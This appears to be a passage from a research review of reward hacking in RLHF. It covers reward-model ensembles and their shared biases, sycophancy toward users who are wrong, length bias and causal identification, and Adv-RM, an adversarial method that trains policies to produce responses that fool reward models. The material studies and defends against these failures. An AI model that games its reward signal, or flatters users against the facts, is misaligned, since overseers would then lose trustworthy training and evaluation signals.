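Suppose n reward models are independent draws from one training process, and let r̄ be the average of all the reward models the process could produce. As n grows, the true quality achieved by optimizing the ensemble's mean approaches the quality achieved by optimizing r̄. The gap shrinks at a rate of at least 1/√n whether or not the models share a bias. If they share no bias, r̄ is the true reward; otherwise, the policy approaches the one that is best under the biased reward.

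The proof first shows that the mean of n independent draws is typically within a multiple of 1/√n of r̄, then that optimizing similar rewards gives policies of similar true quality. But the constant in the second step has a worst-case value of about 5 billion if all scores lie between −1 and 1 and β = 0.1. The theorem therefore establishes the limit a growing ensemble approaches but is little help in estimating how many models a developer needs. Monteiro Paes and colleagues did not test it with real ensembles.

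A small example shows both outcomes. The starting policy is equally likely to give an honest answer, worth 1 point, or a padded answer, worth 0. With β = 0.5, a policy trained on the true reward would give the honest answer 88% of the time, so its average quality would be 0.88. Each reward model scores the honest answer correctly but is equally likely to score the padded one 2 points too high or 2 points too low. In the last column, every model also adds 1.5 points to the padded answer.

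| Reward models averaged | Quality with independent errors | Quality with a shared bias as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 0.84 | 0.30 |
| Unlimited | 0.88 | 0.27 |

A larger ensemble brings the policy close to the best possible quality when the models' errors are independent, but makes it worse when they share the bias. Even one model with the bias leaves the policy slightly below the starting quality of 0.50. Adding models lowers quality further because averaging cancels the individual errors that sometimes offset the bias. If the bias were smaller, with every model adding only 0.5 points to the padded answer, a larger ensemble would raise quality from 0.52 to at most 0.73.

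The theorem also shows what Eisenstein and colleagues' two kinds of ensemble can achieve. If all the members are fine-tuned from one base model, adding more of them leaves that model's own errors in r̄. Adding more pretraining runs averages out the errors specific to each run, but not any bias from the preference data.

Afrin and Shihab also describe the effect of correlated errors with an effective ensemble size, the number of independent models whose average would have the same error variance. In one of their tests, four judges had an effective size of only about 1.5. By their variance formula, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, which would limit the effective size to about 1.8 however many judges were added. However, they measured errors against another learned judge. Random noise in that judge's scores looks like an error shared by the whole ensemble, so the true effective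 size may be larger.

### Shared biases in public reward models

All five public reward models that Fein and colleagues tested rewarded agreement with users who were wrong. Public reward models often differ in base model and training data, so this overlap is more surprising than it would be among Eisenstein and colleagues' models. For each model, the team took questions on which the model scored the correct answer highest, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The table shows how often the model then favored the user's answer (ideally 0%).

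| Reward model | Agreement with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 63% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 58% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 43% |
| Skywork V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 31% |
| Skywork V2, Qwen3 8B | 24% |

The AllenAI and Skywork models based on Llama 3.1 8B differ by 27 points in agreement bias. The two 8-billion-parameter Skywork models, which share a training pipeline but have different base models, differ by only 7. In this small sample, training seems to have influenced agreement bias more than the base model did.

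Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, found a similar bias in three other reward models trained on human preferences, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They used factual questions in which the user suggested an answer or challenged the assistant's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 under an instruction to correct any mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on a similar share of prompts for all three models, roughly 30% to 40%.

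The bias also affected which answers best-of-n selected. Increasing n made the selected answer more likely to agree with the user if agreeing answers had the higher average reward on that prompt, and less likely otherwise.

Some of the measured bias may come from style, because the instructions to agree could also have made answers more encouraging or confident. The prompts also include questions where agreeing is harmless, such as one about a favorite color.

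Shapira and colleagues trace the bias toward agreeing answers to the raters. They prove that if raters favor agreeing answers over corrections, a reward model with unlimited data that can fit the raters' choices exactly will give agreeing answers a higher average reward. They measure the raters' preference by the average log-odds of choosing the agreeing answer. Training more reward models on choices from the same raters would therefore reproduce the bias.

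Neither study reports whether the same prompts mislead different reward models. For an ensemble, this overlap matters more than the overall error rates. If three models each favor agreement on 35% of prompts and their errors are unrelated, all three fail together on only about 4% of prompts, and a cautious rule for combining their scores could prevent many of the failures. If they all fail on the same 35%, no rule for combining their scores would help.

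Mixing base models should still help with some biases. According to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), reward models built on Llama favor words related to agency, such as achievement, while those built on Gemma favor words related to communion, such as care for others. The underlying language models have the same biases. In an ensemble containing both, the difference would show up as disagreement, but averaging the two scores wouldn't necessarily give the right reward.

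Evidence from other tasks suggests that mixing base models has limits. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared language models' answers to questions. On one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same provider or with the same architecture made more similar errors. So did more accurate models, even from different providers, so mixing base models may become less useful as the models improve.

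Reading models' internal activations doesn't avoid shared errors either. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), models judged whether claims were true. The correlation between different models' errors was 0.25 for their written answers and 0.28 for probes, which are small classifiers that read the activations. Contradictions can expose some shared errors without labels. If two models both accept a claim and its opposite, both must be wrong about one of them. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the check misses the error.

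### What would settle the question

Eisenstein and colleagues changed only the random seeds, so all their reward models for a task shared an architecture, a pretraining corpus and training labels. A fuller experiment would vary the sources of error one at a time. Each row below keeps the differences between ensemble members from the rows above and adds another.

| Added difference | Errors that averaging could then reduce | Main errors that would remain |
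|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning seed | Accidents of one fine-tuning run | Those of the base model, preference data and raters |
| Pretraining seed | Accidents of one pretraining run | Those of the corpus, architecture, preference data and raters |
| Base model family | Biases of one corpus or architecture | Those of the preference data and raters |
| Preference dataset | Accidental patterns in one dataset | Those of the raters |
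| Group of raters | Preferences peculiar to one group | Preferences that all the groups share |

The choice of base model is a promising place to start. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, found that model size and initialization affected performance most.

The experiment would have to measure errors on responses from optimized policies, since reward models that look the same on held-out data can differ on these responses. It would also need a measure of quality that doesn't share the reward models' biases. For tasks without a definite answer, Afrin and Shihab propose using two such measures with unrelated errors, for example an exact checker and a separate learned judge. Subtracting each measure from the reward models' scores gives two sets of estimated errors. The covariance between the two sets recovers the reward models' shared error without the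 noise of either measure. In their test on math problems, 80 pairs of answers were far too few for a useful bound, and they estimate that about 100,000 would be needed.

Researchers could run a first test without training new models, by scoring Shapira and colleagues' agreeing and correcting answers with many existing reward models and counting the prompts on which all of them favor agreement. If models with different bases, data and raters still make the same mistakes, adding more of the same kind is unlikely to help, and developers would need evidence from outside the ensemble, such as fact-checking.

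## Can preference data separate causes of quality from artifacts?

Augmented pairs and causal losses work only if someone knows which features make a response good. RRM assumes that only features tied to the prompt matter, Crome uses a language model's list of attributes, and the MMD penalty requires developers to name an artifact. If developers could learn the causes of quality from preference data, they could check these assumptions or do without them. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that preference data only partly identify the causes. For example, RRM's guarantee holds only if its designers' causal graph is right and an answer written for another prompt is worse.

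### Accurate reward models that produced bad policies

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) used three simulated robot tasks with an exact formula for the true reward. They trained an expert policy on that reward and replaced some of its actions with random ones to get attempts of varying quality. In each pair of attempts, they labeled the one with the higher true reward as better. They trained the reward models on 52,326 pairs, with inputs that included everything needed to compute the true reward.

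| Task | Test accuracy of reward model | Success rate, policy trained on true reward | Success rate, policy trained on learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 82.7% | 10.0% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 99.0% | 60.3% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 97.0% | 1.3% |

Poor optimization can't explain these failures, because in all three tasks the learned reward was higher for the worse policy. In the feeding task, the worse policy had a learned reward of 277 and a true reward of −27, while the better policy had a learned reward of 124 and a true reward of 129.

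In the robot feeding task, the true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth. Most attempts in the data approached the mouth from the front, where the signed difference between the two positions shrinks with the distance. The reward model learned to favor a lower signed difference, so the robot moved the spoon toward the head and even behind it. The spoon's position does affect quality, but the reward model extended the pattern beyond the range of the data. The same can happen with length.

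The reaching task involved a true artifact. Fast-moving attempts in the data had slightly higher rewards, and the robot arm learned to spin. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the policy.

The scratching task was the hardest to fix. Tien and colleagues tried more data, larger reward models, perfect labels and inputs without irrelevant features, and the policy still failed. It improved drastically when they added an input that recorded whether the robot had performed the scratching motion.

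These reward models were small networks trained from scratch. Language reward models start with extensive knowledge about text, so their failure rates may differ. But the results add to the evidence that test accuracy is a poor guide to policy quality. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

### Why more data of the same kind does not help

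*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives an example from the video game CoinRun. The coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin. More levels of the same kind wouldn't correct this, because both goals lead to the same behavior on every level.

Preference pairs have the same problem when two features always change together. Liu and colleagues showed, for artifacts and quality, that a reward model can then shift weight from one feature to the other without changing any prediction. These weightings all have the same training loss, however many pairs there are. Training settles on one of them based on factors such as the starting weights and which feature is easier to learn.

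### What a causal claim requires

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, adapt the framework that statisticians use for drug trials. The prompt and the two responses are the treatment, and the rater's choice is the outcome. The aim is to predict what raters would choose if they saw any given prompt and pair. Three conditions are enough to make this possible:

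- The recorded label is the choice that the rater would make on seeing that prompt and pair.
- The prompts and responses that a rater sees are unrelated to that rater's preferences.
- Every combination of a prompt and two responses has some chance of appearing.

No text dataset can meet the last condition, because there are too many possible responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar instead assume that a text influences the choice only through a limited set of features, and that every combination of those features can occur. Under these assumptions, the average choice for a combination also predicts choices between new texts with the same features.

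The following invented dataset fails this requirement because two of the four combinations never occur.

| Answer | In the data? | Reward for completeness | Reward for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short and incomplete | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| Long and complete | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Short and complete | No | 1 | 0 |
| Long and incomplete | No | 0 | 1 |

A reward model that rewards completeness and one that rewards length rank every pair in the data the same way, so no test on similar data can distinguish them. But they score a long, incomplete answer differently, and a policy can easily produce one.

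In real data, such combinations are usually rare rather than absent. If labels contain no noise, only pairs in which the two features favor different responses help to determine how much weight each feature deserves. For normally distributed differences with correlation ρ, the share of such pairs is

1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested the effect on UltraFeedback, using its scores for truthfulness and instruction following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction following, and built training sets of 15,000 pairs with different correlations between the two scores.

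| Correlation in training data | Share of conflicting pairs by the formula | Accuracy on similar pairs | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

Raising the correlation from 0 to 0.9 lowered performance by 6.7 points on conflicting pairs but only 1.7 on similar ones. The correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so the problem is realistic. The reward models were small networks that used fixed embeddings from a language model, and a fully trained reward model might learn more from the few conflicting pairs.

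### When the people who ask are also the raters

The condition about raters fails when users judge answers to their own prompts. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about specialized topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like jargon more than other people do. A reward model may then learn that jargon improves medical answers for everyone.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar studied this kind of confounding with Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, in which one set of prompts comes with judgments of helpfulness and another with judgments of harmlessness. Earlier work had added synthetic labels so that every pair of responses had both kinds of judgment. The two researchers varied how often the type of prompt matched the rater's objective in the training data, then measured accuracy on mismatched cases, such as a judgment of helpfulness on a prompt meant to elicit harmful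 behavior.

| Matching examples in training | Ordinary model | Separate heads | Separate heads and adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |

All three models used the rater's objective. The ordinary model took it as an input, while the other two had a separate scoring head for each objective. One of those two also had an adversary trained to predict the objective from the shared representation, and training removed the information that made this prediction possible. Neither design helped when the training data contained no mismatched examples. When 10% of the examples were mismatched, the version with the adversary beat the ordinary model by three points.

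Real datasets rarely record what a rater was trying to achieve. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking raters for their reasons or inferring their objectives from other information. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) also cites work on instrumental variables. Here, an instrumental variable would change which responses appear but affect the rater's choice in no other way.

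Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and that weaker assumptions may be enough when the data come from several environments.

But even data that met every condition would show only what causes raters' choices. If flattery sways raters, a perfect causal analysis would identify it as one of those causes. Treating flattery as an artifact requires a judgment about quality that the preference labels don't contain.

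### Rewrites that change too much

Counterfactual rewrites can supply combinations of quality and artifacts that are missing from the preference data. For instance, a language model could remove useful content from a long answer while keeping its length. But rewriting often changes other features too.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show how this distorts measurements of what a reward model rewards. They had GPT-4o rewrite film reviews that started with a vowel to start with a consonant, and vice versa, which should not affect the reward. One review that started with a vowel was full of typos and scored −7.6. Its rewrite scored −5.6, because GPT-4o had also corrected the typos. Comparing the two scores would wrongly suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points.

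Their solution is to rewrite the review a second time and compare the two rewrites. When GPT-4o changed the corrected review to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the estimated effect of starting with a vowel is zero.

Let W be 1 if a response has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of y that sets W to w. For each response, RATE computes

if W = 1: r(x, Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(x, Re(y, 0))

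if W = 0: r(x, Re(y, 1)) − r(x, Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

and averages the results over the dataset. Both texts in each comparison have gone through the rewriter, so they should both contain its usual side effects. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n responses, under two main assumptions:

- The side effects have the same distribution whether the rewriter adds the attribute or removes it.
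- The side effects add to the reward separately, without interacting with the attribute.

The vowel experiment varied the number of typos in reviews that started with a vowel. As the typos increased, both single rewrites and a simple comparison of average scores suggested that starting with a vowel had an increasingly negative effect, while RATE's estimate stayed close to zero.

The team then tested leading reward models. RATE estimated a much smaller effect of length than the simple comparison of long and short responses did, and the team suggests that length bias may be mainly a product of naive evaluation. One model had been designed to correct several biases of another, including length bias. RATE indicated that this model reduced length bias less than the simple comparison suggested, and that it may have begun to penalize complexity.

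RATE's correction can be large. In one example, an uncapitalized answer about shooting games scored 0.117, its longer rewrite 0.155, and the shortened version of that rewrite 0.147. Comparing the original with the longer rewrite gives an estimated length effect of 0.038, while RATE's estimate is 0.007.

However, length doesn't fit the first assumption well. A rewriter usually lengthens an answer by adding content and shortens it by removing content, and these changes don't cancel. RATE therefore measures the combined effect of length and the content that comes with it. Some attributes are also poorly defined for some texts. When GPT-4o was asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, it produced a question about folding them so that they're "annoyingly the same size".

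RATE corrects an average, so an individual pair of rewrites can still differ in unintended ways. Developers who want cleaner training pairs could at least compare texts that have both been rewritten. Crome instead compares rewrites with originals, but its rewrites are preferred about as often as they are rejected. Before filtering, the rewriter's general style should therefore be about equally common in preferred and rejected texts.

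### Features that are partly quality

Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish two kinds of features. Some, such as punctuation in a review, are irrelevant to the label, and a model should ignore them. Others, such as the word "not", have an effect that depends on context, and even an ideal reader has to use them. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) separates the question of whether a feature alone predicts the label from the related question of whether changing the feature would change the label.

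Length doesn't fit neatly into either category, because a longer answer may contain more information, more padding or both. Suppose that information and padding are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, that quality equals information, and that length is the sum of the two. The best reward that is independent of length is then proportional to

information − padding

Its correlation with quality is 0.71, whereas rewarding information alone would give a correlation of 1. It still ranks answers of equal length correctly, but it gives an answer with two units each of information and length the same score as an answer with neither.

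Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, found that a GPT-4 judge responds more to information than to length. When they repeated an answer three times, the repeated version won fewer than half of its comparisons with the original. Detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. But GPT-4 may favor information more than people do. In one example, it preferred a long answer where people preferred a concise one.

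Removing the influence of length can harm both the reward model and the policy trained with it. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites experiments by Bu and colleagues with two methods, one that balances lengths in the data and one that uses separate outputs for length and quality. Both methods lowered accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which raters favored the longer response. After PPO with the data-balancing method, the policy's answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before training, and the policy lost 45% of its comparisons and won 25%.

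By contrast, Li and colleagues conclude from benchmark results that reducing length bias does not harm a policy's reasoning or knowledge. But this is only weak evidence about the effects of removing length's influence entirely. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), which proposes another correction, leaves open whether human preferences are independent of length. Users sometimes ask for longer answers, and people often prefer thorough ones.

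Making the reward fully invariant to length therefore seems to be the wrong goal. Fein and colleagues aim only to stop length from changing the reward when correctness stays the same. They test this on math questions with a concise correct answer, a wordy correct answer and an incorrect answer. The test requires a way to check correctness, which many open-ended questions lack. The right length also depends on the task, since a summary should usually be more concise than a story.

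Rewarding information instead of length wouldn't solve the problem either. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested models that judge answers about images. The models were over 65% accurate when the more informative answer was misleading in 32% of pairs, but only slightly better than chance when it was misleading in 50%.

### What a list of attributes can and cannot supply

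A language model can turn a vague idea of quality into a list of features that suit a particular prompt. The list can also guide rewrites that add examples the data lacks, such as long answers with missing content. In the scratching task, adding one well-chosen feature helped where more data had failed, which suggests that listing features this way can be valuable.

But we can't tell from the list whether it is complete. In another version of the feeding experiment, the policy succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model's input included all the relevant features, but only 4.0% of the time when that input left out the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the gap mattered because it kept the reward model from learning the right reward, even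 though the policy could do the task without that information.

A list can also include artifacts, because training on human preferences may have given the model that writes it the same bias toward polish or detail that raters have. The lists from Crome's two oracles overlapped considerably, but both models come from Google, so the overlap is weak evidence that the lists are right.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose collecting responses that differ in a single feature, along with raters' reasons for their choices. An experiment built on this idea could test a list directly:

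1. Assign prompts at random to raters who did not write them.
2. Combine the model's list with features it omits, such as length and formatting, and with features that raters mention in their reasons.
3. Write answers that cover every combination of a few of these features, and put each answer through the rewriter the same number of times.
4. Have raters compare answers that differ in one feature. About 800 independent comparisons per feature would give an 80% chance of detecting a 55% to 45% preference.
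5. Measure usefulness separately, for example by checking facts or testing whether readers can solve a problem after reading the answer.

A feature that changes raters' choices but not an answer's usefulness would be an artifact, even if it were on the list of causes of quality. If an unlisted feature made answers more useful, the list would be incomplete. Researchers could then train one reward model with the original list and another with the corrected one, optimize a policy against each, and compare how useful the policies' answers are.

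## Do the gains survive strong optimization of the policy?

Most of these methods kept their advantage over ordinary reward models in their designers' tests, but some designers optimized the policy far more strongly than others. RRM and Crome, the two leading augmentation methods, had some of the mildest tests. Under stronger optimization, the policy's quality has usually peaked later and fallen less than with an ordinary reward model, and only a few experiments have found no decline.

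### The strength of each test

Measured by KL divergence, the best-of-n experiments range from at most 2.5 nats for Crome's n = 32 to 8.4 for Coste and colleagues' n = 12,500. The scores should differ proportionally less. If they are normally distributed, the best of 32 responses should score about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 12,500 about 3.9.

Reinforcement learning can move a policy much further than best-of-n. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran PPO to a KL divergence of more than 200 nats, which best-of-n would need about 10^87 samples to match. That divergence is about 24 times the one in Coste and colleagues' test, but the ratio overstates how much more demanding the PPO test was, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. The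 divergence also adds up over the words of a response, so longer responses tend to raise it.

DPO is hard to place on this scale. In Liu and colleagues' DPO test, the reward model ranked only answers from the starting policy. The policy could learn to imitate overrated answers among these, but it never received a reward for a new exploit it found during training. Crome's DPO test had three rounds, so the later rounds provided some of this feedback.

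The table shows the strongest test of each method and whether true quality fell as optimization increased.

| Method | Strongest test | Judge of true quality | Model sizes | Did quality fall? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRM (Liu and colleagues) | Best-of-64 (3.2 nats); DPO | Language model | 9B | Not up to n = 64 |
| Crome (Srivastava and colleagues) | Best-of-32 (2.5 nats); three rounds of DPO | GPT-4; safety and math tests | 9B | Safety did |
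| Caution score (Yu and colleagues) | Best-of-512 (5.2 nats) | Correct answers | 3B policy | Slightly |
| CausalRM (Yang and colleagues) | PPO | Correct answers; language model | 7B | Not on math |
| Ensembles (Coste and colleagues) | Best-of-12,500 (8.4 nats); PPO for 10,000 steps | 7B gold model | 1.4B policy, reward models up to 1.3B | Hardly, with a cautious rule and a small KL penalty |
| Ensembles (Eisenstein and colleagues) | PPO with a weak KL penalty | Larger reward model; PaLM 2 | Reward models up to 3B | Yes |
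| Merged experts (Fu and Xue) | PPO for 3,000 steps | Gold model | Reward models up to 1.5B | Yes, after a higher peak |
| Adversarial training (Bukharin and colleagues) | Reinforcement learning | 70B gold model; language models | 8B | Later than with an ordinary reward model |
| Iterated RLHF (Wolf and colleagues) | PPO beyond 200 nats | 7B gold model | 410M policy, reward models of 70M and 160M | Slightly, after four rounds |

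The longest runs used some of the smallest policies. Results differ across studies on whether larger policies overoptimize sooner, so findings from a policy with 410 million or 1.4 billion parameters may not carry over to a large one.

Tests with known correct answers give the most trustworthy evidence, because the reward model's artifacts can't bias the measure of quality. In Yu and colleagues' results, accuracy with the caution score falls slightly after its peak as n increases, although they describe it as improving steadily. Yang and colleagues tracked both the predicted reward and the share of correct math answers throughout PPO. Accuracy fell during training with the ordinary reward model, GoalRM and InfoRM, most sharply with InfoRM. With CausalRM, the predicted reward and accuracy followed the same trend.

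### Benchmark accuracy and the trained policy

Developers could skip these expensive tests if a reward model's benchmark accuracy predicted how good a policy it would produce. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) checked this with 113 reward models. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model has to score one good answer above three bad ones. Each model also picked the best of 16 answers to questions from seven other tests. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the picks, so accuracy is a good guide at this level of optimization, which is at most 1.8 nats.

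Benchmark scores were a much poorer guide under PPO. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model, with each of 17 reward models and averaged its results on nine tests. The policy's average was 54.1 before PPO. Reward models that matched the policy raised it to about the same level whether their benchmark scores were as low as 49.8 or as high as 68.5, and that level was close to the 60.3 that DPO achieved with the same preference data. Several of the highest-scoring reward models did much worse because they did not match the policy. Some were built on Llama 3.1 Instruct, which shares a base model with Tulu but had different later training. Others were trained on prompts unlike those used in PPO. The researchers therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself.

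The results may understate the differences between these reward models, because the team reported only the best checkpoint from each policy's training. A reward model whose policy peaks and then collapses gets the same result as one whose policy reaches the same peak and stays there.

Whether the policy improves can also depend on the test. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with each of seven reward models. All seven raised its AlpacaEval score, from 23.7 to between 41.2 and 72.3. On Arena-Hard, another test of general ability, four of the seven lowered its score from the initial 42.3. One of those four, Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model, lowered it to 39.2 despite being a top performer on RewardBench 2.

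A more accurate judge can produce a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy for creative writing. The version from step 300 agreed with the gold judge on more of a fixed set of test pairs than the version from step 250 (82.3% versus 79.2%), but it produced a worse policy.

The length of the run can also reverse a comparison. In another of their experiments, a fully trained judge that reasons before its verdict brought the policy to a peak gold rating of 803, but the rating fell to 501 by step 460. An untrained version of the judge, only about 60% accurate, brought its policy to 542 by the same step. A developer would therefore prefer the trained judge if training stopped at the peak, but not if it continued to step 460.

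Reward models with similar accuracy can produce policies of very different quality. In Yang and colleagues' math experiment, InfoRM scored 66.1% on preference pairs, against 67.9% for the ordinary reward model, but the policy trained with InfoRM had a solve rate about 20 percentage points lower.

Accuracy is a poor guide partly because it counts every misranked pair equally, even though errors on responses the policy never produces do no harm and an error on a single pattern it can easily reproduce may ruin the run. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some errors even help training with policy-gradient methods such as PPO. The variance of a reward model's scores for a policy's responses also affects the outcome, as shown in work by Razin and colleagues that Malik and colleagues cite. A reward model could rank every response correctly and still give the policy little to learn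 from if the scores were nearly equal.

### Conservative training before reinforcement learning

Developers often train a policy on fixed preference data and then continue with reinforcement learning. *Pessimism's Paradox* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports that keeping the policy close to familiar responses in the first stage makes reward hacking more likely in the second, contrary to a common assumption.

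They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy with DPO on UltraFeedback at three values of β, the coefficient that keeps a DPO policy close to its starting point. They then trained each version further on GSM8K, using the mean score of three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models as the reward. To measure reward hacking, they divided the learned reward and the true accuracy by the absolute values of their starting levels, then subtracted the accuracy ratio from the reward ratio. The damage score is the area under this gap over the run, counting only the parts where the gap is positive.

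| β in DPO | Damage score | Average disagreement between reward models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.310 | 31.1 | 1.80 |
| 1.000 | 43.0 | 2.03 |
| 2.379 | 145.8 | 2.09 |

The most conservative policy had almost five times the damage score of the least conservative one, but this is weak evidence for the paradox. Three values would fall in this order by chance one time in six. The gap was also negative for most of the training. Accuracy had grown more than the learned reward relative to where each started, which is the reverse of reward hacking.

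The damage scores may also depend heavily on how the team scaled the results. At the lowest β, the gap fell as far as −3 million. The team adds about 0.0000001 to each starting value to avoid dividing by zero, so accuracy that was zero at the first measurement and later reached about 36% would produce a gap of this size. The damage score counts a negative gap as zero, so one unlucky first measurement could have made the least conservative policy look almost free of reward hacking.

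The proposed mechanism has problems too. Sahoo and colleagues argue that a high β lowers the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, and that the narrower policy produces responses on which the reward models are unreliable. But the three policies had almost the same entropy, between about 0.81 and 0.82, and the most conservative policy's responses were the closest to the reward models' training data. The paper's formal proposition is also that entropy falls as β rises, but in the appendix's proof, entropy rises with β.

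All three settings may have been very conservative. The lowest β was three times the highest value that Raychev and colleagues tried in their own DPO experiments, which would help explain why the three policies were so similar. The coefficient of the KL penalty in the second stage was also proportional to β, so the results can't separate the effect of cautious early training from that of a stronger penalty later.

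The second stage used the ensemble's mean as the reward, with no penalty for disagreement, so these results are not evidence against uncertainty penalties during reinforcement learning. Disagreement among the reward models was about 16% higher under the highest β than under the lowest. If that difference is real, a disagreement penalty would have been larger where the reported damage was worst.

A simpler drawback of caution is that the policy may not improve much. Raychev and colleagues repeated online DPO at five strengths of regularization. In each run, the judge compared new responses from the current policy. Weakening regularization by lowering β from 0.1 to 0.002 raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122 in the data they analyzed, although the increase was not perfectly steady. At these levels, strong regularization limited improvement more than reward hacking did. That may change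 in longer runs or with a weaker judge.

### Turning exploits into training pairs

A penalty discourages the policy from exploiting an error but leaves the error in the reward model. Bukharin and colleagues instead search for responses that fool the reward model and train it to reject them. Their method, Adv-RM, works as follows:

1. Take the target reward model R₁ and a second reward model R₂, which can be the same kind of model trained with a different random seed. Scale both so that their scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.
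2. Train an adversarial policy by reinforcement learning to maximize R₁ − λR₂, with λ around 10. The policy earns this reward only if R₁ scores the response above its average for the starting policy's responses to the same prompt. Otherwise it gets a much lower reward.
3. Keep the responses for which R₁ − λR₂ is unusually high, at least 1.96 standard deviations above its average for ordinary responses.
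4. Pair each of them, as the rejected response, with an ordinary response that R₁ scores above average. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the preference data, retrain the reward model from scratch and repeat.

The large λ trains the adversary to produce responses that R₂ scores low. With λ = 10, a response scored 1 by R₁ and −1 by R₂ gets a reward of 11, while one scored 3 and 2 gets −17. With λ = 1, the rewards would be 2 and 1, so training would push the adversary away from good responses much less strongly. In a test with a gold model, an attack counted as a success if R₁ scored the response above average while the gold model scored it in the lowest few percent. The full method succeeded 92.9% of the time. Weighting both reward models equally cut this to 16.4%, and dropping the minimum score for R₁ cut it to zero.

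The attack also worked on three leading public reward models. People who compared the adversarial responses with ordinary ones confirmed that the reward model had preferred the worse response in 100% of cases for Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for Llama-Nemotron 70B and 79% for Nemotron-4 340B. The 70B model could reward gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the 340B model could reward responses without punctuation. Attacks on one model transferred weakly to others or not at all.

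Bukharin and colleagues prefer this approach to penalizing disagreement directly. Among ordinary responses, their measure of disagreement correlated at only −0.05 with the gold score, so a penalty would mostly add noise. Among the adversarial responses, where disagreement was much higher, the correlation was −0.70. High disagreement is therefore a useful sign of a bad response, but small differences in disagreement are only weakly related to quality.

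The team then used the retrained reward models to optimize Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with others to the same prompt. With an ordinary reward model, quality peaked after about 50 steps when a gold model supplied the labels and about 80 when people did. With Adv-RM and human labels, the policy stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps. Its peak quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit is that reward hacking starts later. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 83.3% to 84.0%, so developers would have had little reason to expect the improvement in stability.

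Two rounds of the method tripled the computing time, from 224 to 672 hours on A100 processors. Using more than about 1,000 adversarial pairs lowered the quality of the policy, perhaps because the pairs are so similar that the reward model overfits to them.

The search also shares a limitation of ensembles, which Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge. If both reward models give a padded answer a score of 3, the adversary receives a reward of −27 and learns to avoid padding. The method therefore finds errors in one model that the other can detect, but misses an artifact that both have learned from the same raters.

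### Repeating the whole cycle

New preference labels can expose errors that all the reward models share, because a human rater may notice them. In iterated RLHF, developers optimize a policy, collect preferences between its new responses, retrain the reward model and optimize again. The retrained reward model has then learned from the responses that exploited the previous one.

Wolf and colleagues ran four such rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of responses to 1,000 prompts, and the policy trained for 6,000 PPO steps with a very weak KL penalty. The team repeated most experiments with eight random seeds.

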